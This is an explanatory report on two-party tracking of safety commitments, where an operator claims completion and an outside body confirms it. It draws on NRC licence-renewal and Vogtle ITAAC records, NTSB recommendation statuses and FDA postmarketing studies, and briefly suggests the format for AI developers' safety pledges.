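# Tracking the completion of safety commitments by operators and independent regulators

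## What a two-party record of safety commitments is

A two-party record is a list of safety commitments with two separate entries for each. In the first, the organisation that made the commitment states that it has kept it. In the second, an outside body confirms that the statement is correct. A commitment counts as closed only when both entries are present. Nuclear regulators and plant owners in the United States have kept roughly this kind of record for more than twenty years, and the same format could in principle work for the safety commitments that AI developers publish.

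### A renewed reactor licence

Reactor licence renewal is a simple example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, issues a first licence for 40 years and can extend it, typically to 60. Because pipes, cables and concrete have aged by then, a plant's owner applies for the extension with promises to find and manage the effects of ageing, such as examining the bottom of a water tank, starting a programme for buried pipes or rewriting the procedure for checking masonry walls. Much of this work remains to be done when the agency grants the new licence, so the licence carries a condition. Under the standard wording in the NRC's *Commitment Completion Letter Requirement*, the owner must carry out the listed activities by a given date and must notify the agency in writing once the work "is complete and can be verified by NRC inspection". NRC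 inspectors follow a separate instruction, Inspection Procedure 71003, which the agency introduced through its *Change Notice 02-044* (2002) so that they would verify that owners had done what they promised during the application.

The NRC may at first have thought of its inspections as a response to the letter, but it has since separated the two. In the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About License Renewal Inspection Procedure (IP) 71003*, staff write that the licensing office handles the letter and that the inspections do not depend on it. The regional office and the plant agree on an inspection date, usually before the work is due. Under the current procedure, the NRC's *Post-Approval Site Inspection for License Renewal* (2023), a team comes 3 to 12 months before the extra 20 years of operation begin, which leaves the owner time to fix any problems. A smaller inspection follows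 5 to 10 years into that period.

### The parts of the record

Here the *operator* is the plant's owner, which made the promise and has to carry it out. The *outside body* is the NRC, which checks the operator's claim. A *commitment* is the operator's stated promise to do a specific thing for safety, whether or not the law requires it.

NRC staff use "commitment" more narrowly. In their procedure, a "regulatory commitment" is an explicit written statement that the owner will take a specific action, on a matter that does not warrant a binding requirement. Anything binding is an "obligation", which the owner generally cannot change without the agency's prior approval. The NRC can enforce a promise that a licence condition lists or refers to. If an owner breaks a promise that appears in no requirement, inspectors can record a finding but not a violation. A register that uses the wider sense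 of "commitment" includes both regulatory commitments and obligations.

A *completion claim*, such as the owner's letter, is the operator's statement that it has carried out a commitment. *Confirmation* is the outside body's recorded finding that the claim is correct, so an inspection without a recorded finding does not confirm the claim. *Closure* is a commitment's status once both the claim and the confirmation are on record.

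For any of this to mean much, the two parties need an *acceptance criterion*: the result, settled beforehand, that the operator must show before a commitment counts as complete. The NRC has one for inspection programmes that recur over the years. It regards such a programme as implemented when the owner has

- written or revised the procedures, approved them and authorised them for use on site;
- entered the tasks in its scheduling database, with a due date, a grace period and a frequency;
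- marked the tasks as a renewal commitment in its own tracking system;
- kept an auditable link between the promise and the tasks that fulfil it;
- made sure that the necessary resources are available.

An inspector can check each of these against a document or a database entry, which would be much harder with a promise to "strengthen" a programme.

The NRC has been less consistent about keeping the register itself. The 2002 procedure had an attachment listing the outstanding commitments of every plant with a renewed licence. The 2005 version (NRC, 2005) had a separate attachment for each plant, covering commitments that inspectors had not yet been able to review or verify as resolved. The 2023 version has a table showing where to find each plant's commitments, which for most plants is an appendix to the NRC's safety evaluation report. Macfarlane (2012), then the agency's chairman, came closer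 to a register in a letter to Congressman Edward Markey. Her staff attached a table giving the location of each plant's commitment list, along with the reference number of the inspection report or the date of an inspection still to come. A reader could use the table to check a plant's commitments against the inspection findings, but only by opening both documents and matching the items by hand. The public register for the new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, is organised item by item.

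### Four states an item can be in

A record of each commitment's status can show unfinished work that a summary omits, as an inspection at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania illustrates. The renewed licence for Unit 1 came with 60 commitments, and five inspectors reviewed 45 of them in January 2022. The NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Unit 1* (2022) gives a status for each of the 45, with 38 marked complete and seven incomplete. The inspectors were satisfied that the owner would finish the work on four of the incomplete items, but kept Commitments 25, 34 and 35 open for further inspection. The covering letter mentions none of these statuses. Its only sentence on the results states that the team identified no findings or violations of more than minor significance, and the entry under "Additional Tracking Items" in the report's summary is "None".

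With two parties and a yes or a blank from each, an item can be in one of four states.

| State | On record | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party confirms | No completion claim, no confirmation | The work is unfinished, or finished and unreported. The blank alone is no sign that the operator is late. |
| Operator only | Completion claim, no confirmation | The operator considers the work done. The outside body has not looked, or has looked and disagrees. |
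| Outside body only | Confirmation, no completion claim | The work is probably done, but the operator has not yet formally vouched for it. |
| Both | Completion claim and confirmation | The commitment is closed: on the date of the check, both parties found that it met its acceptance criterion. |

Commitments 34 and 35 at Susquehanna, which concern checks on concrete structures, look like real cases of the operator-only state. The owner's files held a closure package for each, dated 25 October and 9 September 2021 respectively, months before the inspectors arrived. A closure package is an internal document, not the formal letter to the agency, so treating it as a completion claim is an inference. The inference is fair because the files held only drafts for several unfinished items. The inspectors disagreed that either commitment was complete. Under Commitment 34, the owner had promised to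 add direction for measuring and tracking decay, along with criteria that would trigger repairs. The inspectors found that its procedures still left these decisions to the engineer in charge, much the same weakness that NRC staff had objected to during the original application.

The operator-only state can also cover commitments that the inspectors never examined. The inspectors did not sample 15 of the 60 commitments. If the operator had declared any of those 15 complete, the inspectors' column would be blank, just as it is for commitments they examined and rejected. A reader could not tell the two cases apart unless the register had a distinct entry for each.

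The consequences of an open item for the owner depend on whether its due date has passed. Macfarlane told Markey that an owner whose work falls short before the due date has to enter the problem in its corrective action programme, and the NRC can inspect again. After the due date, the owner is subject to a violation. She also reported that the agency had never issued a formal notice of deviation over a renewal commitment. This is limited evidence of good performance, because most of the inspections took place before most of the commitments fell due.

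Under the NRC's timetable, inspectors can confirm that an item is complete before the owner claims it is. The owner sends a single letter when it has completed the commitments, but inspectors may have passed individual items months earlier. Until the letter arrives, a reader has good evidence that the work has been done but no formal statement from the party that will have to maintain it.

A regulator can count a commitment as met despite finding defects. Commitment 17 at Susquehanna was a one-time inspection of water storage tanks, which the owner had carried out. The NRC's inspectors then found cracked and missing grout at the base of two tanks, which the owner's past inspection reports did not mention. They judged the fault minor, noted that the owner had entered it in its corrective action programme, and counted the commitment as met.

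### What "complete" means for different promises

Some promises are *one-off deliverables*, which the operator completes once. The NRC expects the owner to have performed such work before the extended period begins, unless the commitment gives a later time. Counting finished tasks can mislead even for these promises. Commitment 25 at Susquehanna was a one-time search for selective leaching, a form of corrosion that removes one element from an alloy and weakens what remains. The owner had finished 107 of 111 planned inspections, or 96 percent, and had dates for the last four. The inspections had found leaching in 12 cast iron components, but the owner had concluded that it needed no continuing programme to watch for more. The inspectors were not persuaded, because the owner had sent only two cast iron parts for destructive testing and one of them was decaying at twice the rate that gentler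 tests had suggested. They kept the commitment open mainly because of how the owner proposed to respond to the results, and the last four inspections would not have settled that.

A *standing duty* lasts as long as the plant runs. At Palo Verde, in Arizona, Commitment 38 requires the owner to inspect certain enclosed electrical conductors, which the plant would need to recover from a station blackout, before the extended period and every ten years thereafter. The NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2024) reports that inspectors left the item open because staff had yet to inspect and test some sections. Even if the staff had finished, another round would still have been due later. Anyone checking a standing duty can confirm only that the operator has met it so far and has arranged to keep meeting it, or, in the NRC's phrase, that the programme is "ready, but not completed". Such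 an entry needs the dates of the last check and the next one, since the arrangements can change over time. Susquehanna's owner had extended the interval between inspections of its main turbine casing from 10 years to 14 with no evaluation to justify the change. The inspectors caught this but still marked the commitment complete once the owner had logged the problem.

A *conditional promise* has the form "if X happens, we will do Y", and X may never happen. Part of Palo Verde's Commitment 39 is a conditional promise. Heating, cooling and changes of pressure slowly use up the fatigue life of a reactor's metal parts, and engineers express the share already used as a number that must stay below 1.0. The owner promised to take corrective action whenever the figure for any monitored location is on course to reach 1.0 within the next two or three operating cycles. Suppose a part stands at 0.85 and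 gains 0.06 per cycle. It would reach 1.0 in two and a half cycles, so the owner would have to act now. After reviewing the procedure, the monitoring records and the work orders, the inspectors found that the owner had implemented Commitment 39. They could confirm that the trigger and the instructions for responding to it were in place, but nobody can check whether the owner would act in time until a part approaches its limit. A register should therefore have two separate entries for a conditional promise, one recording that the operator has set the trigger and prepared its response, and another recording that the trigger condition has been met and the operator has responded.

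Commitments often mix these kinds. Palo Verde's Commitment 15 required the owner to revise its procedures for the fire water system, and to replace the sprinklers before they are 50 years old or else test a sample and repeat the test every ten years. The owner had finished the procedures but still had to draw up plans and work orders for the test, so it kept its own tracking item open, and the inspectors kept the commitment open too. Recording each part on its own line would show the finished work, which a single open entry hides.

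### Records that look similar

A self-report has only the first of the two entries, in which the operator lists its promises and marks them complete. The owner's letter to the NRC would be a self-report if there were no inspection to go with it. An outsider's score has the second entry but not the first. A third party grades a company by criteria the third party chose, often using public documents, as with some scorecards of AI developers' pledges. The company may never have claimed that it finished the item being graded, so even an accurate score can leave nobody at the company answerable for a statement.

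A product certificate also involves two parties, a maker who applies and a body that certifies, but the certifier compares the product with a standard that all makers share. Renewal commitments are an operator's own promises. They differ from plant to plant, and some run for decades after the check.

### Why both statements are wanted

The operator knows far more than any inspector can. At Susquehanna, the operator's staff had made 107 examinations for a single commitment, while five inspectors had less than three weeks for 45 commitments. For the main team inspection, the NRC recommends a sample of more than 70 percent, and the inspectors rely on the operator's work orders, test results and engineers. The claim also establishes who is responsible. Under NRC rules, whatever an operator tells the agency must be accurate in all material respects, and the agency may cite an inaccurate statement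 as a violation. If the regulator alone declared the work done, an operator could later answer that the regulator had approved it.

An operator with a deadline, on the other hand, has reason to find its own work sufficient, and it can wrongly record a commitment as complete without lying. Susquehanna's Commitment 35 extended regular inspection to the plant's spray pond, including its concrete liner. The staff had traditionally regarded concrete under more than a foot of water as inaccessible, so they had not inspected it. Divers on an unrelated annual mollusc survey had reported cracked and spalling concrete below the surface. Their reports were in the owner's files, but it took inspectors with no stake in the narrow reading of "accessible" to compare them with the commitment.

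The NRC has less to gain than the owner from a commitment being wrongly recorded as done, but it does have something to gain. It relied on these promises when it granted the licence, and its staff write that public confidence in the process "hinges on" the agency's confirmation that owners have kept them. Its inspectors also do not normally question the agency's earlier judgement that a programme was adequate unless there is an obvious technical problem. Their confirmation is therefore good evidence that the owner did what it promised, but much weaker evidence that the promise was enough.

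## A public register in use at the Vogtle nuclear plant

Southern Nuclear Operating Company built Units 3 and 4, the two newer reactors at the Vogtle plant in Waynesboro, Georgia, under *combined licences*. A combined licence allows a company to build a reactor and later run it, provided the finished plant meets a list of standards in the licence. According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, these standards are the plant's ITAAC, and the company cannot operate the reactor until the agency has found that the plant meets all of them.

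The NRC published the operator's notice and its own review of each item in a single status report, so readers did not have to match two sets of documents by hand, as they must for renewal commitments.

### The three parts of an item

Each item consists of a design commitment, a required check and an acceptance criterion. The design commitment states a feature the plant will have. The check is an inspection, test, analysis or some combination of these. The criterion may be a level of performance, a physical condition or a particular result from a test or analysis.

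A reactor's safety equipment runs on several independent groups of cables, called divisions, so that a single fault cannot disable all of it. One design commitment in the Vogtle licence is to keep these divisions separate from each other and from the plant's ordinary cables. The check is an inspection of the installed cables. Inspectors noted in the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) that Southern Nuclear planned to walk through every room of the containment and auxiliary buildings for this inspection. The operator meets the criterion if the walk-through shows that the cables are separated as required.

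Under the Atomic Energy Act, the criteria in a licence must together be "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, as the licence and the law require. Most of the criteria come from the reactor's certified design. The original Unit 4 list had 818 entries from the design of the AP1000, the model built at Vogtle, and 51 specific to the site, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*. Southern Nuclear therefore did not write most of these commitments, but it took them on with the licence and had to show that its plant met them.

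The operator may build at its own risk before the NRC has accepted any item. If the result falls short of a criterion, the operator cannot accept it on its own authority. It can fix the work or apply to change the licence, and a change to an item from the certified design also requires an exemption.

### From the first notice to the final finding

Section 52.99 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 52.99) governs the notices. Its current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, under the title *Inspection during construction; ITAAC schedules and notifications; NRC notices*.

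The process can begin with an *uncompleted ITAAC notification*, which the operator must submit if any items remain open 225 days before the scheduled fuel-loading date. It describes the procedures and methods the operator will use to complete those items. The rule does not require the NRC to review these plans, but the NRC agreed to do so at Southern Nuclear's request. This allowed the two sides to settle disputes over what a requirement meant before the operator did the work.

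Once the operator has done the work, it sends an *ITAAC closure notification*, which is the completion claim. The notification has to summarise how the operator did the check and why the result shows that the plant meets the criterion, in enough detail for a reasonable person to follow. The industry's guideline defines that person as someone who already knows the relevant regulations and engineering.

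An NRC reviewer then fills in an evaluation form. One completed example is the NRC's *ITAAC Closure Verification Evaluation Form (VEF-ICN)*, which staff signed in December 2019 for Unit 3 item 2.6.09.05b. It has ten statements, each with a space for "Yes", "No" or "N/A". By answering yes, the reviewer affirms among other things that

- the item's wording in the notification matches the licence;
- the operator's method is sound, and repeating it would give much the same result;
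- the notification contains enough information to show that the plant meets the whole criterion;
- NRC inspectors have finished any inspections they planned for the item, and no related finding is still open;
- a representative of the operator has signed.

Two reviewers and two approvers sign this form. A favourable decision is the NRC's confirmation, although a paragraph on the form makes it provisional. If the notification is inadequate, the NRC rejects it and the operator has to submit a new one.

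From time to time the agency publishes a list of accepted items in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. One such notice, the NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2022), covered 132 items for Unit 3 and ten for Unit 4.

Once every item is complete, the operator sends a letter saying so. In its *Notification of Completion of All ITAAC* (2022), dated 29 July, Southern Nuclear affirmed that it had completed and was maintaining every Unit 3 item, and that it knew of no unreported problem with any of them. It asked the NRC to make the final finding under 10 CFR 52.103(g). The agency did so five days later, on 3 August. It could move that quickly because its staff had been reviewing individual items for years.

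### One item in the final Unit 3 report

The NRC printed its final status report for Unit 3 on the day of the company's letter. The report is 98 pages long and opens with a *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report*, which explains the columns. Item 2.1.02.01 has two entries.

| Column | Early entry | Closure entry |
|---|---|---|
| Index number | 12 | 12 |
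| ITAAC number | 2.1.02.01 | 2.1.02.01 |
| Type of notification | Uncompleted | Closure |
| Operator's notification | ML17214A765 | ML20353A351 |
| NRC checklist | ML18107A307 | ML20356A154 |
| Review status | Sufficient Information | Federal Register Notice Published |
| Federal Register number or NRC letter | (blank) | 86FR23756 |
| Construction inspection reports | ML21041A242 | ML21041A242 |
| Vendor inspection reports | (blank) | (blank) |
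| Other notes | (blank) | (blank) |

The index number is the item's place in the original list. The ITAAC number gives the item's section in Appendix C of the licence, where the commitment appears. The entry does not describe the commitment. Other items in the same section refer to documents with "RCS" in their numbers, the plant's abbreviation for the reactor coolant system, so this item presumably concerns that system. A reader has to open the licence to confirm this.

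The long codes link to documents in the NRC's public archive and seem to contain dates. The code for the Unit 4 completion letter begins ML23201, and the agency received that letter on 20 July 2023, the 201st day of the year. If the other codes work the same way, Southern Nuclear's plan for item 2.1.02.01 entered the archive on 2 August 2017 and the NRC's review of it on 17 April 2018. "Sufficient Information" means only that the plan described an adequate method. The agency had not yet considered whether the operator had carried it out, what the results were or what inspectors had found.

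By the same reckoning, the completion claim arrived on Friday 18 December 2020, and the NRC's evaluation form followed on Monday 21 December. Staff had already examined the proposed method, so this short review only required them to compare a written account with the criterion. The status then changed to "Federal Register Notice Published", with a reference to volume 86 (2021) of the Federal Register.

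The only report in the inspection column dates from about 10 February 2021, seven weeks after the NRC accepted the claim. The inspections may have been finished before the NRC accepted it, because the agency was issuing its ITAAC inspection reports quarterly and the reviewer had to confirm that planned inspections were complete. But for those seven weeks, the public could see the agency's conclusion and not the inspection report. The same report also appears in the early entry, next to a review from 2018. The column is evidently a running list of inspections for the item, so it does not show what evidence supported the review beside it.

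This item had no vendor inspections, which take place at the companies that make parts for the plant. Its notes column is also empty, but for other items the column holds small corrections. For item 36, the operator's notification had omitted the word "discharge" from part of the required check. The reviewer noted the error but accepted the claim because the rest of the notification showed that the plant met the criterion.

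### What the NRC looked at for Unit 4

The Unit 4 licence began with 869 ITAAC entries and ended with 364. In between, the NRC approved amendments that merged some items, removed duplicates and changed the content of others. The drop of 505 entries, or 58 percent, therefore does not measure how much work the operator skipped. However, a completion percentage alone is hard to interpret for such a register, because it can rise when the operator completes an item or when the agency approves the removal of one.

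The Unit 3 report handles this fairly well, because a deleted item keeps its row and the row names the amendment that removed it. In an earlier edition, the NRC's *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report* of August 2021, 27 of the first 60 items are marked as deleted. A reader can see that amendment 85 removed items 14 to 18, but has to read the amendment to learn whether their content moved to another item or was dropped from the list.

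For Unit 4, NRC staff reviewed every closure notification to judge whether the operator's account supported its claim, but these reviews did not independently verify that the operator had done the work as described. Inspectors did that for a "carefully selected sample" of items. They also compared some of the notifications with the underlying files to check that the operator had reported accurately. How much a sample can establish about the items outside it depends on its size as well as on how carefully it was selected.

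The register shows this difference. Of the first 60 items in the August 2021 edition for Unit 3, 33 were still live. The NRC had accepted the operator's completion claims for 21 of these and was awaiting claims for the other 12. Eight of the 21 have no inspection report of any kind listed. Inspectors may have examined similar items, or the company's general methods for the same type of work, but the only confirmation the register shows for those eight is a review of the operator's own description. Item 13, by contrast, had 18 construction inspection reports by the final edition. Both kinds of item end up with much the same status, so readers have to look at the inspection columns to see how thorough the check was.

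Besides using these two methods, NRC staff had inspectors stationed at the site, visited suppliers, followed up allegations and assessed the company's overall performance. Before recommending the final finding for Unit 4, they checked that each of the 364 items had an entry in the agency's internal database, an adequate closure notification and no planned inspection outstanding.

### Why a closed item could open again

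A construction site keeps changing after the operator has finished with any one part of it. Workers may replace a component that has already passed its test, or run a new pipe through a room that inspectors have already approved. From the closure notification until the final finding, therefore, the operator must report new information that materially alters the basis for the closure. It does so in an *ITAAC post-closure notification*. Ordinary maintenance does not require one. The NRC lists five thresholds, any one of which is enough:

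- the original closure notification contained a material error or omission;
- after new work, the operator will verify the result by a significantly different approach from the one it first described;
- an engineering change will materially alter the conclusion that the plant meets the criterion;
- the operator has to verify additional items under the same ITAAC;
- some other activity will materially alter the basis for the closure.

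Suppose workers replace a valve in a system that has passed its flow test. The operator probably has nothing to report if it uses an identical valve and repeats the test. If it relies on a calculation instead of repeating the test, it crosses the second threshold. If the new valve has a different design, the third threshold may also apply. The operator may then have to repeat the original check, find another way to verify the result or apply to amend the licence.

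The notification has to show that the plant still meets the criterion despite the new information, so in practice the operator sends it once it has an answer, possibly some time after discovering the problem. To cover this delay, the industry guideline advises operators to alert the NRC within 7 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if they have already declared all items complete. These alerts are voluntary, and the status report has no category for them. The public could therefore still see an item listed as closed when both the operator and the NRC knew that its basis was in doubt.

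Southern Nuclear sent post-closure notifications for four of Unit 4's 364 items, numbers 335, 336, 344 and 534. This low figure may mean that finished work mostly stayed finished, that the reporting thresholds are high, or that the operator missed some cases. The NRC had some protection against missed cases because an inspector at the site read the company's internal problem reports every day, and other inspectors periodically checked whether the company was complying with the reporting rule.

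A post-closure notification does not automatically reopen an item. The NRC explained in its August 2022 notice that if new information suggested it had wrongly accepted a Unit 4 item, staff would decide whether to reopen it, which could include withdrawing their earlier determination. All Unit 4 closures were still provisional at that point, while the Unit 3 closures in the same notice were final because the agency had made its finding for that reactor 12 days earlier.

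This arrangement dates from the start of the system in 1989, when the Commission, which heads the agency, accepted that staff would sign off work during construction. According to a later NRC rulemaking notice, the Commission also said it would make no findings of its own until construction was complete. It has since delegated the final finding to staff, but the timing has not changed. Once staff make that finding, the ITAAC are no longer requirements, and other rules control later changes to the plant. The register therefore records what both parties accepted before operation began, and anyone who wants to know the plant's condition years later needs other sources.

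### The cable inspection of 2021

While building Unit 3, Southern Nuclear found that its contractors had installed many safety cables too close to other cables. The episode is a useful test of outside inspection because the NRC recorded in detail which problems Southern Nuclear's quality-control staff had missed, which ones the company later found and which ones NRC inspectors found.

The first failure was in quality control, where inspectors had approved 26 packages of electrical work, some dating back to 2019, without noticing that the cables or their supports did not conform to the design. In November and December 2020, the company's staff walked through the plant and wrote 57 reports of inadequate separation. A wider search found about 600 discrepancies in 22 systems. The company stopped work in March 2021. In its own investigation, it blamed a culture in the construction organisation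 where standards "were not being followed or enforced".

The company's quality-assurance department, which is meant to be independent of the builders, named a related problem as its top concern in its December 2020 report. Crews installing ordinary equipment were interfering with safety equipment. The department did not issue a formal finding until March 2021, after more cases had occurred. NRC inspectors later observed that the company had not examined why the finding took so long.

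On 20 April 2021, NRC inspectors found that workers had tied safety cables to ordinary ones inside two cabinets of switches for the reactor coolant pumps, although the design required at least an inch between them. The company's own search had missed this. The company then examined all eight cabinets of that kind and the eight that hold the switches for shutting down the reactor, and found separation faults in all 16. The faults affected all four safety divisions, so electrical disturbances in ordinary equipment could have impaired every division, which their separation is supposed to prevent.

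The special inspection team that the NRC sent in June found further defects in the supports for safety cables, including loose bolts, badly seated nuts and a clamp of the wrong type. Quality control had accepted all the examples cited in this finding. The NRC rated the defects as having very low safety significance because analysis showed that the equipment would still have worked. The other two findings concerned the wiring in the cabinets and the company's slowness in finding and correcting faults. In November, the NRC (2021) rated both as having low to moderate safety significance and announced a further inspection to check the remedies.

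Outside inspectors caught some discrepancies that the operator's checks had missed, but the company found the great majority of the 600 or so when it looked a second time. According to the NRC, the company was also the first to identify the trend. The inspectors contributed mainly by looking in a place that the company had left out of its search.

The NRC concluded that Southern Nuclear's search was "too narrowly focused on cable separation ITAAC" and overlooked wiring inside panels and junction boxes, which those items did not cover. The fault in the cabinets affected no ITAAC, so the company could have completed every cable separation item, and the NRC could have correctly confirmed each one, while the safety cables were still tied to the ordinary ones. The inspectors enforced other quality rules that did apply to the cabinets. Any register of this kind, even one that is legally "sufficient"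 for a decision, can lead an operator to overlook problems that are not on it.

The episode is weaker evidence about the closure process. NRC staff calculated that the faults, if uncorrected, could have affected 24 cable-separation items, but the special inspection did not set out to examine ITAAC. The team reviewed the files behind two closure notifications, mainly to see how the company tracked unfinished work, and reported no finding about either. The agency left it to later inspections to determine whether the repaired cables met their criteria.

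### What a member of the public can check

Anyone with an internet connection can use the Vogtle reports to see whether the operator has claimed completion of each item and whether the NRC has accepted the claim, and can open the documents from both. The August 2021 edition marks missing claims "Not Received", so a reader could tell unfinished work from a gap in the records. If the company had announced that summer that Unit 3 had passed all its checks, a reader could have used the report to show that the announcement was false.

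Southern Nuclear kept the evidence for each claim (test results, completed procedures and calculations) in completion packages at the plant for NRC inspectors. The public gets the company's summary of the evidence and the NRC's form, where most answers are a single word. A reader with engineering knowledge can judge whether the summary is coherent, but cannot verify it without the packages.

Disagreements between the operator and the NRC may also be hard to find. The report has a space for letters in which the NRC explains why it rejected a notification. For Unit 4, however, the NRC sometimes communicated a rejection informally at a public meeting, and the operator then sent a new notification "of record". A reader who sees one notification and one acceptance therefore cannot be sure that the NRC accepted the operator's first notification.

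The report also does not keep a complete record of its own changes. The August 2021 edition has an early entry for item 33, with a plan and the NRC's review of it. The final edition omits that entry without explanation. The *Federal Register* reference for item 43 also differs between the two editions. Neither change casts doubt on the reactor, and both may be routine edits. But readers can detect them only by comparing saved copies, so a similar register should keep superseded entries and date every change.

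The public can also challenge a claim, within narrow limits. The NRC aims to publish a notice of intended operation 210 days before the scheduled fuel loading, and people whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet a criterion, and that this would have specific consequences for safety. The window closes about 150 days before fuel loading, when the operator may not yet have claimed completion of many items. A challenger would have to argue from the operator's plans for those items, which is one reason the rules require the plans. For example, the NRC published the list of 132 Unit 3 items in the August 2022 notice after it had already cleared the reactor to operate.

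### The rule changes proposed in 2026

The process for the notices and the final finding has not changed so far. The eCFR text of 10 CFR 52.99, current to 16 July 2026, dates from August 2012. The agency's overview of the process, updated in August 2026, describes the same sequence that Southern Nuclear followed.

However, the NRC has proposed a broad revision of its reactor licensing rules, following a May 2025 executive order. Power Magazine counts 17 measures in the package, which would amend the part of the code that governs combined licences. The NRC says it would focus its oversight on the most safety-significant systems and allow some early site work under a general licence. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, developers could use that licence to start work on parts of a plant that are not significant for safety before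 they have a construction permit or combined licence.

None of these measures would abolish the two entries for each item or the final finding, but an NRC confirmation could rest on less evidence if inspectors spend less time on equipment in the lower safety categories. Vogtle gives some reason for caution, because the hazard in the Unit 3 cabinets came from ordinary cables that workers had fastened to safety cables. The company's own quality staff had warned that crews installing ordinary equipment were interfering with safety systems. Under the proposal, the NRC would decide whether a structure or system needs prior approval by asking if construction can affect that system's own safety function. That test could miss an ordinary cable, which may have no safety function of its own but can impair the cable next to it if it is badly placed.

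## How status labels record progress and disagreement

When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists a safety recommendation as "closed", the recipient may have carried it out, done something else instead or refused. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States and keeps a public database of the recommendations it has issued since 1967. The database has eleven "closed" statuses and five "open" ones. The separate statuses let readers distinguish a problem that the recipient fixed from a disagreement that the NTSB stopped pursuing.

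The Vogtle status report had separate columns for the operator's notice and the NRC's review. Other public tracking systems often have a single status per item, and readers have to work out from its wording which party's judgment it records. When an agency lists an item as "closed", therefore, it does not always mean that both parties consider the work done.

### Recommendations after transport accidents

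The NTSB's database contains recommendations that the agency has made to operators such as railways, to manufacturers, and to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The recipient may never have agreed to act. According to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the agency "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". A recommendation leads to a commitment only if the recipient replies that it will act.

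The NTSB asks for that reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. Federal law sets a deadline for the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. In July 2026, the department replaced its 1994 procedures for replying (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). An agency that has not yet done the recommended work must now say that it will adopt the recommendation in full, that it will adopt part of it or an alternative, or that certain barriers prevent adoption. It must give a timetable for any action and reasons for anything short of full adoption.

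NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the labels. An item begins as "Open—Await Response". When a reply arrives, it becomes "Open—Response Received" and keeps that label until the Board's members approve the staff's evaluation. The Board may then find the planned action acceptable, find an alternative plan acceptable, or choose "Open—Unacceptable Response", which means the recipient disagrees or is acting too slowly. Only the Board can move an item to "closed", and it relies mainly on the recipient's letters and supporting documents.

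One recent closure followed the 2022 crash of a seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, which killed all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled the aircraft's pitch, and the mechanism had come unscrewed in flight. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, revised its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair the mechanism or take it apart. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the Board closed its recommendation for this change and two related ones in April 2026. The closure indicates that the manual has changed but doesn't establish that every mechanic follows it.

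The NTSB uses "Closed—Unacceptable Action" to stop tracking a recommendation without reaching agreement. The status is meant mainly for cases where the recipient disputes the need for action and the NTSB no longer expects to persuade it. Whenever the NTSB closes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation or the Coast Guard in this way, it must give Congress both sides' reasons. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives these reasons for seven recommendations. The recipients' replies fit the definition poorly, because in six of the seven cases the recipient claimed that it had already addressed the recommendation or fulfilled its intent.

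In recommendation A-21-49, for example, the NTSB asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about a particular accident and to stress the existing guidance on airlines going through upheaval, such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had described the accident in a daily broadcast to all employees and considered its actions complete. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast predated the recommendation and did not stress the guidance. It then closed the item because the FAA planned nothing more. The item counts as "closed" in the database even though the NTSB rejected the FAA's claim that it had completed the work.

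In 2025, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations in an acceptable status and 12, about one in ten, in an unacceptable one. Six of the 15 closed recommendations to the FAA had an unacceptable status. Anyone who tracked only the number of open recommendations would have mistaken those six closures for progress. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were labeled "Open—Unacceptable Response", including 60 to the FAA. The NTSB does not count overdue items separately, and this label covers both recipients that refuse and those that are slow.

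NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* lists 1,143 recommendations, across all recipients, as open on 30 September 2025. Of these, 454 concerned highway safety and 300 aviation. Some of the agency's other totals are hard to reconcile. Its web page, updated in August 2026, gives 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures for 2025, but does not explain why these figures differ from the annual report's. The annual report also gives 82 percent as the share of *closed* recommendations that recipients have implemented, while the performance report gives 82 percent as the share of all recommendations *issued*. These can hardly both be right, because more than a thousand recommendations were still open.

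Even accurate totals would not settle some disputes. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations, and the FAA has responded to nearly three dozen. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed six and planned to address more than half by the end of 2026. In July, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (WTOP, *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, since six is a small share of 50. To check, a reader would need to know which six the FAA meant and how the NTSB has classified each one.

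### Studies that drug companies owe after approval

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, questions may remain that only a further study can answer. If the company agrees in writing to do a study that the law does not require, FDA calls this a postmarketing commitment. FDA can also require a study, for instance to assess a known serious risk, and calls this a postmarketing requirement. It tracks both in the same database.

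FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* lists seven statuses for a study: pending, ongoing, delayed, terminated, submitted, fulfilled and released. The first five come from the regulations on what companies must report, as FDA explains in one of its reviews, while "fulfilled" and "released" come from the agency's own guidance. "Submitted" means that the company has sent its final report but FDA has not yet given a written decision. "Fulfilled" means that FDA has reviewed the report and is satisfied that the company met the terms. The company must file a status report every year until FDA tells it in writing that every study for that drug is fulfilled or released, so it cannot end the tracking on its own.

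The label "Submitted" is ambiguous. It covers both completed and abandoned studies, provided the company has submitted a final report. It also seems to cover both reports that nobody at FDA has opened and reports that FDA has read and found inadequate, because the definition depends only on whether the agency has sent its letter.

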